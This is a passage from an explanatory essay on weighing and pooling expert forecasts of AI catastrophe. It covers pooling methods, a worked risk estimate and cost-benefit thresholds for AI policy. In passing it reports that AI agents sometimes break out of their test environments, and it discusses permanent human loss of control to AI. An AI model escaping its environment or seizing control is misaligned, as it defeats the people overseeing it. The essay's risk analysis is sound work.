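The last two steps are the hard ones. A team could easily write test questions about AI, such as how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2026. LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A good answer would show that someone understands cybercrime, but no test question closely resembles human extinction. Colson and Cooke warn that people will reject the weights if they doubt that the test questions measure the ability to answer the target questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted under human direction and review, concludes that there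 is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters, even on when AGI will arrive.

A formal procedure can also make people too confident. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that using experts, collecting several opinions and combining them by a recognized method all raise people's confidence in a safety analysis, and ask whether that confidence is justified. A percentage with a confidence interval from a three-round AI study can look as reliable as the ice-sheet figures, even though nobody tested the AI panelists on questions with known answers.

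### Probability and confidence are separate

The IPCC deals with this problem by rating confidence and likelihood on separate scales. It bases its confidence in a finding on the evidence, rated limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it, rated low, medium or high. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

For low emissions, the panel's latest assessment projects 0.44 meters of sea-level rise, with a likely range of 0.32 to 0.61 meters, from processes that scientists can model with medium confidence. A separate high-impact scenario includes processes they understand less well and has a 17% chance of more than 1.61 meters, according to *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*. Because that scenario is separate, readers may look only at the likely range. Willy Aspinall, a member of the ice-sheet team, said in a University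 of Bristol press release that doing so "will likely lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks".

On these scales, a careful summary of the 2024 AI Impacts result might read: "The median AI researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (limited evidence, low agreement)." The percentage alone would not show that the evidence is limited. The claim that AI agents sometimes break out of their test environments would get a much better evidence rating, because investigators have documented several cases.

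### Two groups and more than one average

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Two common ways to combine such figures are the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean is (3% + 0.38%) / 2, or about 1.7%. For the geometric mean, the reader first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.0309 and 0.0038. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which converts back to a probability of about 1.1%.

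The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks one group's figure is right but can't tell which. If she gives each group a 50% chance of being right, her probability has to be 1.7%. Cooke's method also uses an arithmetic mean, but with unequal weights.

People who prefer the geometric mean of odds usually argue that it gives the same result whether a reader updates on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose both groups learn of an event that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Their estimates rise to 23.6% and 3.7%, which have an arithmetic mean of 13.6%. A reader who instead took the arithmetic mean first, getting 1.7%, and then updated it would reach 14.7%. With the geometric mean of odds, she gets 9.8% in either order.

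Answers near zero can distort the geometric mean. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.1% to about 0.02%, while the arithmetic mean would still have been 1.5%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else says. Since many people can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million, the arithmetic mean is probably safer for extinction surveys.

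Both calculations weight the groups equally, although the figures come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Weighting the two medians by group size lowers the arithmetic mean to 1.0%.

Whichever average someone reports, they should give the two original figures beside it. The average would be the same if both groups had said 1.7%, but with estimates of 3% and 0.38%, finding out which group reasons better could change a reader's estimate by a factor of eight. Because the groups are so far apart, a policy that makes sense at 1.7% also may not make sense to either of them.

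### A worked estimate

LEAP's median expert put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A reader who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and applies the slow figure to everything else, gets:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

Each ten percentage points she adds to the probability of rapid progress raises the total by 0.8 points. She has also treated moderate progress as if it were slow, which probably makes the total too low. If she splits the remaining 60% into 40% for moderate progress and 20% for slow, and guesses a 5% risk in the moderate case, the total is 6.4%.

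Next she decides how far to trust the panel. She can't infer much from the number of panelists, because many experts who share the same errors count as only a few independent ones. Suppose her own estimate was 1% before she saw LEAP's figures. If she trusts the panel 50%, she gives its 5.2% and her 1% equal weight and gets 3.1%.

| Her probability of rapid progress | 20% trust in the panel | 50% trust | Full trust |
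|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

Distrusting the panel can raise the estimate. If she had started at 20%, giving the panel 50% trust would have left her at 12.6%. Someone who dismisses expert surveys still needs another estimate, which may be worse.

So far she has only a forecast of mass death. To judge how much is at stake, she has to divide that forecast and add harms that LEAP's question leaves out. Say she expects a fifth of these catastrophes to end in extinction, which is about 0.6%, and humanity to recover from the other 2.5%. She also gives a 2% chance that people permanently lose control to AI without mass deaths. Those are all forecasts. Her values come in when she compares each outcome with extinction:

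| Outcome | Probability | Badness if only people alive today count | Badness if future generations count heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Mass death, then recovery | 2.5% | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Permanent loss of control, no mass deaths | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| Total, as an equivalent chance of extinction | | 1.1% | 2.6% |

On the second view, the danger is more than twice as serious, even though the forecasts are the same. She can also add other harms to the table. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about authoritarianism, and the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Whether this risk belongs in the table depends on how long she expects such governments to last and how bad she thinks they would be.

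### How far should a reader defer?

One option is to adopt a pooled expert figure as it stands. A good mathematical argument for this is that the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. If two experts say 0% and 10% and the truth is 2%, their squared errors are 4 and 64, an average of 34. Their mean, 5%, has a squared error of only 9. The first expert was closer than the mean, but a reader who can't tell which expert is best does better on average by using the mean than by picking one at random. She also avoids favoring an expert because she agrees with him.

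A reader who wants to defer to the experts has no single pooled figure to adopt. The figure could be 1%, 5% or 16% depending on the survey and the pooling rule, and she has to choose among them. Each AI Impacts answer is also partly a value judgement, and pure deference on values is much harder to defend than deference on facts.

A second option is to treat the surveys as one input, as in the worked estimate. This lets her use things the respondents didn't know. AI Impacts' latest respondents answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face, and she can adjust for that. But she has no formula for deciding whether to give the panel 20% or 80% of the weight, so she can easily pick whatever weight keeps her close to her starting opinion. Choosing the weight before looking at the figures would help. She may also count the same evidence twice if her starting opinion came from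 reading the same experts.

Third, she can set the surveys aside and judge the arguments herself. Most survey respondents are not specialists in AI risk, and the arguments are public. Someone who works carefully through Carlsmith's six premises may have thought about the question longer than the typical respondent. She will also understand her conclusion well enough to revise it when one premise changes. However, laypeople are bad at telling a sound argument from a well-presented one, and even a careful reader can't tell by reasoning alone whether a safety technique will work on a more capable system.

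A reader can give the surveys different weight on different parts of the question. She can defer heavily to them on what AI systems will be able to do next year, treat them as one input on whether people could contain a dangerous system, and judge from the arguments how bad a peaceful loss of control would be.

### When 1% and 10% lead to the same decision

A decision depends on more than the probability p of a catastrophe. It also depends on the loss L if the catastrophe happens, the share r of the risk that a policy would remove, and the policy's cost C. The expected benefit is p × r × L, so the policy is worth its cost if p is above a threshold:

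p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a catastrophe kills 800 million people, and count each death as a loss of $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries. The total loss is $800 trillion. With invented costs and effects, two policies compare like this:

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit at 1% risk | Expected benefit at 10% risk | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
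| Independent testing of AI systems | $10 billion | 1% | $80 billion | $800 billion | 0.125% |
| A long pause in AI development | $2 trillion | 5% | $400 billion | $4 trillion | 5% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 10% should both support the testing, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. They should disagree about the pause, because its threshold lies between their estimates. The reader in the worked estimate would reject the pause if they trusted the panel 50%, which puts the risk at 3.1%, and narrowly accept it if they trusted the panel fully, which puts the risk at 5.2%.

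If the pause removed 30% of the risk instead of 5%, its threshold would fall to about 0.8%, and even the person at 1% should support it. If it raised the risk, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. The large surveys collect estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but almost none of how much any policy would change that likelihood. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also argues that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change it. It recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies.

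Governments may face such choices soon. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The consequences are harder to estimate than the table suggests. The same review describes a common argument that preparing too little for advanced AI would do far more harm than preparing too much, then lists harms this argument tends to leave out. Rules can favor large companies over new ones, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. The review recommends starting with measures useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems, and deciding in advance which developments would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems finishing software projects that take several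 weeks.

A further objection is that very small probabilities of vast losses shouldn't dominate policy. Suppose a charity claims a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. If the future holds a trillion lives, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, which beats a health program that is certain to save 500. A rival charity could win the funding just by describing a larger future. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of helping from a one-in-a-billion chance of doing harm, so the calculation depends on numbers that no evidence supports.

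This is a good objection to the charity's claim, but it is much weaker against the testing policy. That policy was worth its cost at a 1% risk even when only people alive today counted, and the ice-sheet team told planners to consider a sea-level rise that its experts thought fairly unlikely even with 5°C of warming. The objection is strongest against someone who puts the risk at one in a million and justifies a costly policy by counting trillions of future people. At that probability, the testing's expected benefit to people alive today would be $8 million, far less than its $10 billion cost.
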